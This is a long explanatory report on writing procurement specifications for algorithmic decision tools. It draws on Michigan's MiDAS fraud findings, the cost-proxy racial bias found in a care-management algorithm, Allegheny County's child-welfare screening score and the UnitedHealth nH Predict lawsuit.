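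In *Bauserman*, a class action in the state courts, the Michigan Supreme Court limited claims in 2019 to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015, and in 2022 allowed them to seek damages from the state. The Michigan Department of Attorney General announced a $20 million settlement that October (*Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022). The Court of Claims gave final approval in January 2024 (*Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). Some claimants were still returning forms that summer, nine years after the shut-off.

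*Enrolled House Bill No. 4982* (2016) forbids Michigan's unemployment agency to use averaged quarterly wages to reduce benefits. The *Michigan Employment Security Act* now bars any finding of fraud based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy, and requires an employee to examine the facts and decide independently. Since July 2026, the agency must also check whether a claimant qualifies for certain waivers before it starts recovering an overpayment.

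The state chose the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS in 2022. NewsBreak's repost of a Detroit Free Press article, *Michigan's UIA selects Deloitte to replace unemployment insurance system*, reports an estimated cost of $78 million over ten years. The agency's new director, Julia Dale, complained that under the old system she depended on the vendor for fixes and even for data. In its announcement, *New modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023), the agency promised that the new system would identify fraudulent claims accurately, provide dashboards and give the agency more control. The new platform, MiUI, launched in full on 9 November 2026, according to the Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026).

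More control makes it easier for the agency to correct a bad rule, if somebody notices it. The legal ban is stronger because it sets an absolute limit on procedure. But it does not limit how often examiners may be wrong, and the old cases with staff involvement suggest that they could be wrong often. Deloitte's other work for the state shows why the buyer should write the limit on errors itself. KFF Health News' *'I just wanted to give up'* (2026) found that Michigan's Medicaid eligibility system, which Deloitte operates, had wrongly denied coverage to disabled people. Deloitte said it had found no fault that caused routine denials, and added that states own such systems and set their specifications.

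### A weighed cost and a hard limit

A buyer can include harm in an objective in two ways. Let B be the benefit of a tool at a given setting and H the number of people it harms. The buyer can give each harm a weight λ (lambda) and choose the setting that maximises B − λH. Alternatively, the buyer can set a hard limit h on the number of people harmed and choose the setting that maximises B subject to H ≤ h.

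Suppose that a fraud tool has three settings, and that B counts only money that people truly owed. All the figures are invented.

| Setting | Money recovered | False accusations | Score at $2,000 each | Score at $8,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $2.0m | 20 | $1.96m | **$1.84m** |
| Medium | $3.0m | 150 | $2.70m | $1.80m |
| Broad | $6.0m | 850 | **$4.30m** | −$0.80m |

If false accusations are priced at $2,000 each, the buyer would choose the broad setting, which falsely accuses 850 people. A ceiling of 50 false accusations would allow only the narrow setting. The buyer would also choose the narrow setting at a price of $8,000 each, so a high enough price may seem to have the same effect as a ceiling.

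It does so only while the other numbers stay the same. If benefits rise and the sums recovered double, the scores at $8,000 become $3.84 million, $4.8 million and $5.2 million. The broad setting now scores highest, although it harms exactly as many people as before. The ceiling still allows only the narrow setting. A buyer who would be appalled by that switch considers the harm an unacceptable outcome and should write it as a limit.

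Hard limits also have a weakness, because they don't distinguish between outcomes below the ceiling. If 50 false accusations is already below it, a tool gets no credit for reducing them to 10, and the limit doesn't help a buyer choose between the two settings. The buyer can combine a ceiling that the tool may never exceed with a penalty for each harm below it.

### Payment terms as a second objective

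The table was favorable to the tool because it left out money taken from innocent people. An objective that counts all money recovered would include that money, and so would reward false accusations that the accused people don't answer.

Suppose the agency collects $1,200 on average from an innocent person who does not respond, and spends $300 on a hearing when one does. If a share q of innocent people do not respond, the agency gains an average of 1,200q − 300(1 − q) dollars from each false accusation. It breaks even when q is 20 per cent. If clear letters to current addresses reduce q to 10 per cent, the agency loses $150 on each false accusation. If 70 per cent do not respond because they never see the letter, it gains $750. On this measure, bad notices improve the agency's performance, even if nobody intended them to be bad.

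The calculation applies to how a buyer judges a tool or pays for one. A vendor paid a share of recoveries aims to increase that payment, whatever fairness requirements are in the specification. The calculation does not explain how MiDAS worked, because MiDAS followed fixed rules and did not maximise anything.

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, is trying a payment of this kind. Under its WISeR model, which began in six states in January 2026, companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments, including skin substitutes and some nerve-stimulator implants. Medicare pays each company a share of the spending its reviews prevent, adjusted for quality. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request, and the doctor or hospital can then resubmit it.

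These safeguards matter, but a company can still weigh the quality adjustment against what it earns from wrongful refusals, and the clinician's signature does not change that calculation. If the share is 15 per cent and a company correctly refuses treatments worth $10 million, it earns $1.5 million. If it also wrongly refuses another 100 treatments at $10,000 each, and nobody contests them, its fee rises to $1.65 million. If Medicare then cuts the whole fee by 5 per cent for poor quality, the company still receives about $1.57 million, which is more than the $1.5 million it would have earned without the wrongful refusals.

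A flat fee per review, whatever the decision, would remove the reward for refusing, though it might encourage hasty work. Alternatively, Medicare could withhold the whole fee for any quarter in which wrongful refusals exceed a ceiling. Either way, reported savings cannot show whether the model works, since right and wrong refusals both increase them. Medicare would need to recheck a random sample of refusals, including those that patients and doctors accepted.

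### How to write an unacceptable outcome

An unacceptable outcome needs five parts. For a fraud tool like Michigan's, one entry might read as follows, with invented numbers:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm to a person | A claimant who did not intend to deceive the agency receives a finding of fraud |
| Observable event | An independent examiner, working from the original records, cannot find evidence of intent |
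| Ceiling | No more than 6 of 300 findings in a random sample |
| Who counts | The state auditor, who reports to neither the agency's director nor the vendor |
| By when | Every quarter, and before collection starts on any finding in that quarter |

A buyer should define the *harm* first so that it doesn't choose an event to count just because it is convenient. If Michigan had counted only money wrongly collected, it would have missed most of the people it accused. The first review overturned 20,965 fraud findings, after which the state repaid $5.4 million to 2,571 people. The others may have paid nothing, but they still had a fraud finding and a large debt on record.

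Staff must be able to observe the *event* without the victim's help. Appeals are a poor basis for the count, since people who never saw the notice do not appeal. The independent examiner also needs the original wage records, because an examination based on the averaged figures would repeat the mistake.

A small sample can reveal a gross failure. At the final review's reversal rate, an auditor who checked 20 computer-made findings in late 2013 would have expected to reverse 17. Confirming a low error rate takes a larger sample. If a sample of n cases contains no errors, the true rate is probably below about 3/n, which is 15 per cent for 20 cases and 1 per cent for 300. If the *ceiling* is 6 errors in 300 cases, a tool with a true error rate of 2 per cent would exceed it about four times in ten, and a tool with a rate of 1 per cent about three times in a hundred. The buyer should therefore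 tell vendors to aim well below the ceiling.

The same percentage also covers more people as the number of findings grows. Two per cent of 1,000 findings is 20 people, and two per cent of 50,000 is 1,000, so a buyer may want to set a maximum number as well. The *deadline* should fall before the harm becomes hard to undo, which in Michigan meant before the agency seized a tax refund.

### Does zero tolerance make every tool unusable?

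Any tool that flags people will sometimes flag the wrong ones. Examiners make mistakes too, so a ceiling of zero false accusations would rule out both the tool and the manual process. Missed fraud is costly, and the Detroit Free Press article cites a Forbes investigation which found that states using Deloitte systems paid out billions of dollars on fraudulent claims during the pandemic. Excessive caution about fraud can also leave honest claimants unpaid. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that in December 2022 the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80 per cent of them.

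This is a good argument against a single ceiling of zero for every error. A buyer can instead set ceilings in tiers, according to how badly each event hurts someone and how far the agency can control it. For an unemployment agency there might be three:

- *Zero:* the agency takes money on a fraud finding that no employee has independently examined. This is a matter of procedure, and the software can block collection until an examiner has recorded reasons.
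- *Two per cent:* an independent recheck reverses a finding of fraud. Judgement enters here, so some error is unavoidable.
- *Thirty per cent:* the agency sends a questionnaire to someone whose claim proves correct. Answering costs the claimant a few minutes, as long as silence leads to a phone call or a second letter and never to a penalty.

The third tier keeps the tool usable because it allows the tool to ask many questions and be wrong fairly often. A fourth tier could limit how long the agency may withhold payment while it investigates, so that the agency does not meet the second ceiling by leaving cases open. If no affordable product can stay below the ceilings, the agency should not buy one. The vendor may reply that the manual process exceeds them too, so the agency should measure that process before it issues the solicitation.

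## Unsafe proxy metrics: the health-care algorithm that predicted cost

The large number of appeals against Michigan's fraud findings was a sign that something was wrong. A tool that measures the wrong thing can run for years without such a sign, because it does well on the measure its buyers check. The best-documented case is a commercial program that American hospitals and insurers bought to choose patients for extra care. It forecast medical costs accurately for both Black and white patients but ranked sicker Black patients behind healthier white ones.

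### Equal scores and unequal illness

The tool served "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so health systems use software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such tool at a large academic hospital, using its scores, inputs and prediction target together with the patients' medical and insurance records. The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol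 them.

If the score measured need equally well for everyone, Black and white patients with the same score would be about equally ill. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at the same scores. Those severity measures come from laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses are unlikely to explain the gap.

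The researchers then simulated a tool without the gap. They replaced a white patient above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated the exchange until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The increase shows how large the gap was, but a real tool might not achieve it, because the simulation used patients' illnesses from the year the score was supposed to predict.

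Doctors corrected little of the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the hospital had drawn patients at random from the same score bands. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions within each band would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

### Why an accurate forecast of cost misjudged need

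The manufacturer needed a measure of health needs that appears in insurance data, and it chose a patient's total medical spending in the following year. The choice seemed reasonable because sick people usually cost more, insurers record what they pay, and one purpose of the programmes is to save money. A Society of Actuaries comparison of ten widely used tools also judged them by how well they predicted cost.

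The forecasts were good. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and in the top 5 per cent the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. If C is a patient's cost, R is the score and E means the average, then:

E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, white]

For the number of chronic conditions, H, the two sides were not equal:

E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, white]

Both statements can hold because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer inpatient operations and specialist visits, and more of their costs came from emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues point to likely causes including transport, time off work, distrust of the health system and unequal treatment by doctors.

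A simplified calculation shows how a gap in spending becomes a gap in illness. Suppose that each chronic condition adds $2,000 to a white patient's yearly cost, and that an equally ill Black patient costs $1,800 less. A white patient with four conditions then costs $8,000. A Black patient needs 4.9 conditions to reach the same cost, and therefore the same score. A better forecasting method would not close this gap, because a perfect forecast of cost would reproduce it exactly. The manufacturer had left race out of the inputs, but this did not help because spending itself differed by race.

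A hospital that checked the algorithm's cost forecasts against its bills would have found nothing wrong. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the tool would also have passed a conventional validity test, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. The error becomes visible only when someone asks whether the programme is meant to select patients by how much care they use.

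### Other prediction targets

The researchers trained three new models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. "Avoidable cost" means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the top 3 per cent of patients under each model:

| Prediction target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
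|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of the three targets would have been acceptable by the usual standards. They differ by no more than 4.4 percentage points in the costs or illness they capture, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from one target to another. A buyer who compared only accuracy would probably have thought the choice of target unimportant.

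The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams kept the existing inputs and training process but changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 per cent. This was an experimental result. When the study appeared, the two teams planned to include such improvements in a future version, but hospitals were not yet using the revised algorithm.

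### Audits and tools since 2019

The 2019 study describes one tool as it worked a decade ago. Later research has mostly re-examined that study's data or looked at similar tools. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, used synthetic patient records that the original researchers generated from the real ones. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, then grouped patients whose records indicated similar levels of illness.

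Overall, the score predicted 1.35 conditions, close to the 1.36 observed. But it underestimated illness by 0.78 conditions in the sickest group, which contained a third of the records, and overestimated it in the four healthier groups. Part of the racial gap arose because 49 per cent of Black patients' records were in the sickest group, compared with 33 per cent of white patients'. The rest came from differences between Black and white patients in the same group. The researchers' model trained to predict illness left a much smaller overall gap, of 0.13 conditions. They also found that a model trained on cost overestimated women's illness relative to men's by 0.73 conditions, which a check on race alone would have missed.

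A buyer may not need a large dataset to compare targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method called AEquity on the same three candidates: total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. AEquity identified the least biased target using 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the available data.

Developers still build cost models, and some propose using them to choose patients. *Predicting high-cost healthcare users*, a Norwegian study from March 2026, suggests using forecasts of high-cost patients to target preventive care. The forecasts were well calibrated, but the American tool's would have been too. In *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*, Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues (2026) built a model for setting payments to insurers. On a logarithmic scale, it explained 44 per cent of the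 variation in costs, compared with 15 per cent for the existing formula. It also placed 15.8 per cent of Black people in the tenth with the lowest predicted costs, up from 10.1 per cent, and 22.9 per cent of Hispanic people, up from 12.2 per cent. That may be right for paying insurers, but a care programme that used the score to find people in need would move many of them to the bottom of its list.

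Measures other than cost also miss people. *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms* audited the software that American states use to identify medically frail adults and found that it missed most adults with functional disabilities. The gaps were larger for Black, American Indian, Alaska Native and rural enrollees. A redesign that used more diagnoses and dropped the requirement for a doctor's certificate narrowed the racial gaps.

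None of these studies tested the commercial tool in its current form, so a hospital cannot learn from them whether the version it is considering has the same fault. Vendors and researchers may not have checked for it either. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, a 2026 review, cites a count in which only 5 of 84 studies of surgical decision-support tools reported any analysis of equity.

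### Targets, inputs and success metrics

Whether a measure is safe depends on how the tool uses it, so a specification should state which uses of each measure it forbids.

The *prediction target* is what the tool learns to predict. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) drew on work with dozens of organisations and found that tools with the wrong target were far more common than tools that predicted the right target badly. Many clinics, for example, use software to predict which patients will skip an appointment. The clinic wants to know who will choose not to come, but the software learns from every missed appointment, including those of patients who had no transport. A fraud tool that learns from past investigations has a similar fault, because those records show whom staff chose to investigate.

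An unsafe *input* is information that changes the score for the wrong reason. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model that relied on colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These have little to do with strokes, but they identify people who see doctors often, so the model could work less well for people who rarely do.

Whether an input is safe can also depend on what the model predicts. Suppose that, among patients with the same diagnoses, those who live far from a clinic spend less on care and are sicker. A model that predicts cost will use distance to lower their scores, while a model that predicts illness would use it to raise them. When an input is related to the proxy and the real goal in opposite directions, after adjusting for the other inputs, removing it makes a model trained on the proxy better at finding need. *Risk scores, label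 bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* applies this reasoning to care-management tools. If the model predicted illness instead of cost, the buyer would want to keep distance as an input.

A *success metric* is what the buyer uses to judge the tool after buying it. A hospital could correct the tool's prediction target and then undo the benefit by renewing the contract only if total spending fell. Care-management programmes tend to increase spending on primary care and help at home, and patients who previously received too little care may well cost more once they get treatment.

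Checking more cases by the same flawed metric does not solve this. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) simulated an automated judge that systematically overrated some options. Choosing by the judge's scores alone never found the best option. Adding human checks did, and directing them to the most useful cases cost about 10 per cent less than checking at a fixed rate. Because the bias was built into the simulation, the results show how such a metric fails but not how often. In a care programme, the equivalent of a human check would be to have a nurse examine a random sample of patients, including some the tool did not select.

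### Drawing up the list of forbidden proxies

The buyer should start by naming the *real goal*, which depends on the decision the tool will inform. "Find high-risk patients" is too vague. For care management, the goal might be to find patients whose health is likely to worsen and who could benefit from extra help. An emergency department has a different goal, because a first look at a patient is quick and a missed heart attack may be fatal. One hospital that worked on the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* asked emergency doctors and nurses which conditions they would never want to miss, then translated their list into diagnoses, test results and outcomes that its records contained.

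Next, staff list the *measurable substitutes*, including the one the vendor uses. In the playbook's hypothetical example, a manager can say only that her "risk engine" predicts risk, until somebody reads the developer's promotional material and finds that it predicts cost. The solicitation should require each vendor to name the exact variable, the dataset it comes from and the period it covers.

For each substitute, the buyer asks who is under-recorded. Cost misses people who receive too little care, diagnoses miss people who do not see a doctor, and blood tests miss people who have not had one. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a 2026 review, cites a study of asthma models in which 41 per cent of poorer children lacked relevant records, compared with 24 per cent of better-off children.

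A patient with missing data may still be ill. An organisation that wanted to find people with poorly controlled diabetes trained its model only on patients who had taken a blood-sugar test, then used it to score everyone. It planned to send home-testing kits to the untested patients with the highest predicted risk. In early results, these patients were disproportionately patients of colour and from poorer neighbourhoods.

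The fourth step is to test each substitute against an independent measure of the goal. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating tools before deployment, sets three conditions. The measure must not derive from the prediction target or the data used to construct that target, must be one that a clinician can defend as a measure of need, and must come from outside the data that feeds the model. Counts of chronic conditions were a useful check on a cost model, but a buyer that makes them the new target needs a different check, such as blood-pressure readings.

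To run the test, staff sort patients into bands by score, calculate each group's average on the independent measure within each band, and compare the groups at the score where the decision is made. They should set the largest acceptable gap beforehand. Modenesi and colleagues chose tolerances of 0.25 and 0.5 chronic conditions before examining their groups of patients, and the one-condition gap from 2019 would have exceeded both. The buyer should report any comparison with too few patients as untested, because a small sample can't show that a tool is fair.

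If no measure meets the three conditions, *RISED* treats the result as informative only, not as a failure of the tool, and advises the buyer to obtain a better measure. That is fair to the vendor, but a hospital should be more cautious about letting an untested tool decide who gets scarce care.

*AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity*, a 2026 paper, proposes that the developer and the buyer do this proxy audit together before deployment, under independent review. It adds that some inequality appears only after deployment, because enrolment also depends on trust, language and whether staff can reach the patient. The buyer therefore has to keep comparing enrolment with need.

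Finally, the buyer asks what happens once staff or vendors are rewarded for the measure. Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare coverage, shows why this question matters. Medicare pays an insurer more for a member with a higher risk score, which is calculated from age, sex and recorded diagnoses. In 2024 the base payment, before other adjustments, was $12,963 a year for a member with an average score of 1.0, so raising that score to 1.2 added about $2,590. Diagnoses that count toward the score can only raise it, so insurers have a reason to record as many as possible.

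Insurers can also profit without changing any records, by attracting people who will cost less than their scores predict. Shenfeld and colleagues cite an estimate by Medicare's advisory commission that this kind of selection led to $38 billion in overpayments in 2024. They also report that the formula overestimates costs by 46 per cent on average for people with none of the diagnoses it counts. Their more accurate model might reduce the profit from selection, but it still relies on diagnoses that insurers have a financial interest in recording.

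This matters for care management because the best target in the 2019 experiments was a count of chronic conditions. If a hospital paid its clinics for each high-need patient they found, clinics could raise the count by recording diagnoses more thoroughly, and those with more administrative staff would gain most. Such an incentive is realistic, since some of the people interviewed for *Perspectives on healthcare artificial intelligence policy from health equity professionals* expected health-care organisations to benefit financially from using AI to identify high-risk patients.

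For each measure, the buyer can ask a clerk or a salesperson how they would improve the number without improving anyone's health. If that would be easy, nobody's pay should depend on the measure. In a 2020 essay (reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*), Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus treat it as a red flag when people have strategically changed their behaviour to defeat earlier attempts to correct a bias. They conclude that an algorithm would then only cover up a system that needs fundamental change.

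### Ranking the measures that remain

Every measure on the list is a proxy, including the ones that did well in 2019. A patient has to see a doctor to receive a diagnosis, and "need" stands in for how much a patient would benefit from the programme. The five-year survival count in the liver score likewise stands in for the full benefit of a transplant. A specification that banned all proxies would therefore leave the tool with nothing to predict. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats measurement bias as inevitable, and as most serious when it tilts the target against a vulnerable group.

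The buyer can sometimes measure the real thing. In 1977 the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that had used minimum height and weight as proxies for the strength its guards needed, when it could have tested their strength. Usually, though, the buyer has to rank imperfect measures and forbid particular uses of them. For a care-management tool, the entries might look like this:

| Measure | As prediction target | As success metric |
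|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions | First choice, if laboratory results support it in every group | Allowed, unless anybody's pay depends on the count |
| Avoidable cost | Second choice | Allowed alongside a measure of health |
| Blood pressure and blood sugar in a random sample | Too few patients to train on | First choice |
| Total cost | Forbidden | Forbidden, except for reporting on the budget |

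Earlier costs could remain as an input, provided the tool passes the test with them included. The buyer should also acknowledge that the new ranking captures less future spending. In the 2019 experiments, predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost reduced the selected group's share of future spending from 16.5 to 12.1 per cent. A hospital that mainly wants to control its budget may not accept that reduction. If so, it should state budget control as its objective and stop describing the programme as help for the patients who need it most.

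Ranking proxies can become too lenient because a vendor can always argue that its proxy is the best one available, so the prohibitions need to hold even when there is no alternative. If a target fails the independent test at the point where the tool selects patients, the buyer can collect better data or ask the vendor to retrain the model on another target. If neither is possible, the playbook's last option is to stop using the tool and look for another.

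## Override authority: Allegheny County and UnitedHealth

At the hospital that ranked patients by predicted cost, doctors could enrol patients whom the score had not automatically selected, but they corrected little of its error. Two other American cases suggest that the conditions under which staff can override a tool matter more than whether they have the authority to do so. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-abuse hotline often depart from a risk score, and researchers have been able to check whether they do so in the right cases. Staff at the insurer UnitedHealth may also depart from a forecast of how long a patient will need care, but patients and their families allege that the company threatened to dismiss those who did.

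### How the Allegheny hotline uses its score

Allegheny County commissioned the Allegheny Family Screening Tool through a public call for proposals, and university researchers built it. The county's child welfare hotline has used it since August 2016. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker either screens in the report, which sends a social worker to investigate, or screens it out. The worker knows what the caller said and can look up hundreds of items in county records. The tool condenses those records into a score from 1 to 20.

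De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, explain how the score works. One model estimates the probability that the child will be living away from home after an investigation, and the other estimates the probability of another call to the hotline about the child. Both were trained on reports made between April 2010 and July 2014. The software converts each probability into a rank from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest rank among all the children in the report.

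A separate rule uses only the placement ranks. If any child's placement rank is 18 or higher, the screen shows the label "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report. Suppose a call concerns two siblings. The older ranks 12 for placement and 19 for a further call, and the younger ranks 9 and 14. The worker sees a 19 but can close the report without a supervisor's approval, because the highest placement rank is 12.

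The word "mandatory" is misleading, because staff can decide not to investigate a case with that label if they get a second signature. They need nobody's approval to investigate a family with a low score. Between August 2016 and December 2017, staff investigated 66 per cent of the cases that the screen labelled mandatory and overrode the label in the rest. They also investigated around 30 per cent of the cases with the lowest scores. These figures exclude families already under investigation and calls that the law requires the county to investigate, such as those about sexual abuse.

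The score changed which cases staff investigated. Staff investigated about 45 per cent of cases both before and after the launch, probably because the agency investigates as many as its resources allow. But among cases whose correctly calculated placement rank was 18 or more, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that some of its database queries had been wrongly returning zeros. The software could therefore score a family as if it had no history with child welfare services, although the worker could see that history in the records. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen, using 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. Researchers could not ethically have set up this experiment themselves,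 because it would have meant showing false scores to people deciding about real children.

| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label that the correct calculation did not support | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | around 30% |

Workers were good at noticing danger that the score had missed. They were as likely to investigate a case that should have had the mandatory label as one that did have it, even when the displayed placement rank was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at noticing when the score exaggerated the danger. Except in the highest band, they investigated cases with inflated scores about as often as cases with correct ones. They still investigated more than half of the cases wrongly labeled mandatory, although some of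 those families may have needed an investigation for reasons the caller gave.

The visits that followed suggest the workers' judgement was sound. Among investigated cases with a shown score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a child welfare case for more than half of those whose shown score was too low, and for 15 per cent of the rest. The social workers may have relied on the same county records, so this isn't independent proof. The recalculated score is only what the model would have produced with the right inputs, and it can still be wrong about a child.

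Staff overrode 34 per cent of all mandatory labels and 43 per cent of the false ones. If, for illustration, a fifth of the labels were false, staff must have overridden about 32 per cent of the correct ones. The gap between 43 and 32 per cent shows how well staff told false labels from correct ones. A buyer can't learn this from the overall override rate, because an office that overrode 34 per cent of both kinds would have the same rate.

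De-Arteaga and colleagues particularly credit the hotline workers' access to the original records and their experience making these decisions before the tool existed. Workers hired later lack that experience, so the result may not last. The researchers were less sure about the effect of giving a score with no explanation. A list of the inputs might have exposed the false zeros or persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

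People in other fields have been worse at catching errors. Pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to miss problems that the system does not flag, and time pressure makes this over-reliance on automation more likely. A study of sentencing in Maryland, which De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite, found that judges discounted mistakenly harsh recommendations but tended to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

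### Overrides and racial disparity

The effect of overrides on racial disparity depends on the baseline. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the hotline before and after the tool's launch and found that staff screened in a slightly smaller share of Black children and a slightly larger share of white children. Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, both shares rose, a little more for white children. Families in poorer neighbourhoods did not appear to fare differently.

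*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared call workers with the algorithm, using four years of decisions and interviews with workers. The gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children would have been 20 per cent if the algorithm had decided alone, but it was 9 per cent with workers making the decisions. The workers said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the algorithm's limits. The effect on accuracy was less clear.

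These findings are compatible. If a tool's scores are unequal and staff offset much of the inequality, comparing the hotline before and after the launch may show little change. The 20 per cent figure describes a policy the county never adopted, in which the score alone decides. Neither study can show how large the gap ought to be, because nobody knows which of the families who were never investigated needed help.

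Overrides can also widen a racial gap. Kentucky judges receive risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, and Alex Albright (2019) found that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more closely. A buyer therefore can't assume that human discretion will correct a biased tool, and needs to check who benefits from overrides.

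### nH Predict and the alleged staff targets

The company naviHealth manages patients' care after they leave hospital. It began working for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020. Becker's reports in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that naviHealth became Home & Community Care in 2024. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility.

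UnitedHealth Group describes its review process in a court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). By the company's account, a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, follows each patient and can approve further coverage but cannot refuse it. If coordinators can't tell whether a patient still qualifies, they refer the case to a physician, who applies Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. About 1,500 coordinators review continuing stays, and naviHealth employs about 122 of these physicians. nH Predict's forecast helps coordinators arrange home care or safety equipment in time and choose the date of the next coverage review, though coordinators make the final decision on the date.

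Even on this account, the forecast can influence coverage. At each review, the coordinator either authorises more days or refers the case to a physician. If a shorter forecast moves a review from day 21 to day 14, coverage could end a week earlier, even though the physician never looks at the forecast. Earlier reviews may be proper, but an override right that covers only the final decision would not cover the use of the forecast to schedule reviews.

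In November 2023, families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, and the plaintiffs now seek to represent everyone whose benefits the company allegedly denied by using nH Predict. The first plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at 91. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

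The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians and required employees to follow its "rigid criteria" under threat of dismissal, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The newsletter reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the forecast, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. It presents this as fact, but no court has made such a finding.

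If the target existed, it would have left coordinators very little room. One per cent of an 18-day forecast is about four hours. If managers applied the target to a coordinator's whole caseload, 30 such patients would have an allowance of 5.4 days out of 540 forecast days, and approving one extra week for one patient would exceed it. The coordinator would still have the formal power to approve the week, but would miss the target by doing so.

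UnitedHealth denies the allegations. The court recorded in 2025 that the company denied any use of nH Predict. But in its 2026 memorandum, the company described several uses and said that none of them was to deny care. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, rejects the paragraph about threats of dismissal in a single sentence. The company also argued that records of employees' pay and discipline were irrelevant to the case.

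### The "90 per cent error rate" and the state of the lawsuit

The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth knew the tool was inaccurate because patients who appealed won more than 90 per cent of the time. According to the newsletter, the plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, so social media posts are wrong to call this a 90 per cent error rate. If 10,000 patients received refusals, 20 would have appealed and 18 would have won, leaving 9,980 refusals unchecked. Patients with strong cases may also be more likely to appeal. UnitedHealth says the 90 per cent figure seems to come from the whole Medicare Advantage market. As with Michigan's fraud findings, only rechecking a random sample could show how often the refusals were wrong.

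In February 2025, the court dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The other two concern the insurance contract, which states that the company's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive". The dispute is now about whether UnitedHealth kept that promise. A court may therefore hold an organisation to its statement that people make the decisions, and the organisation would then need records showing that they did.

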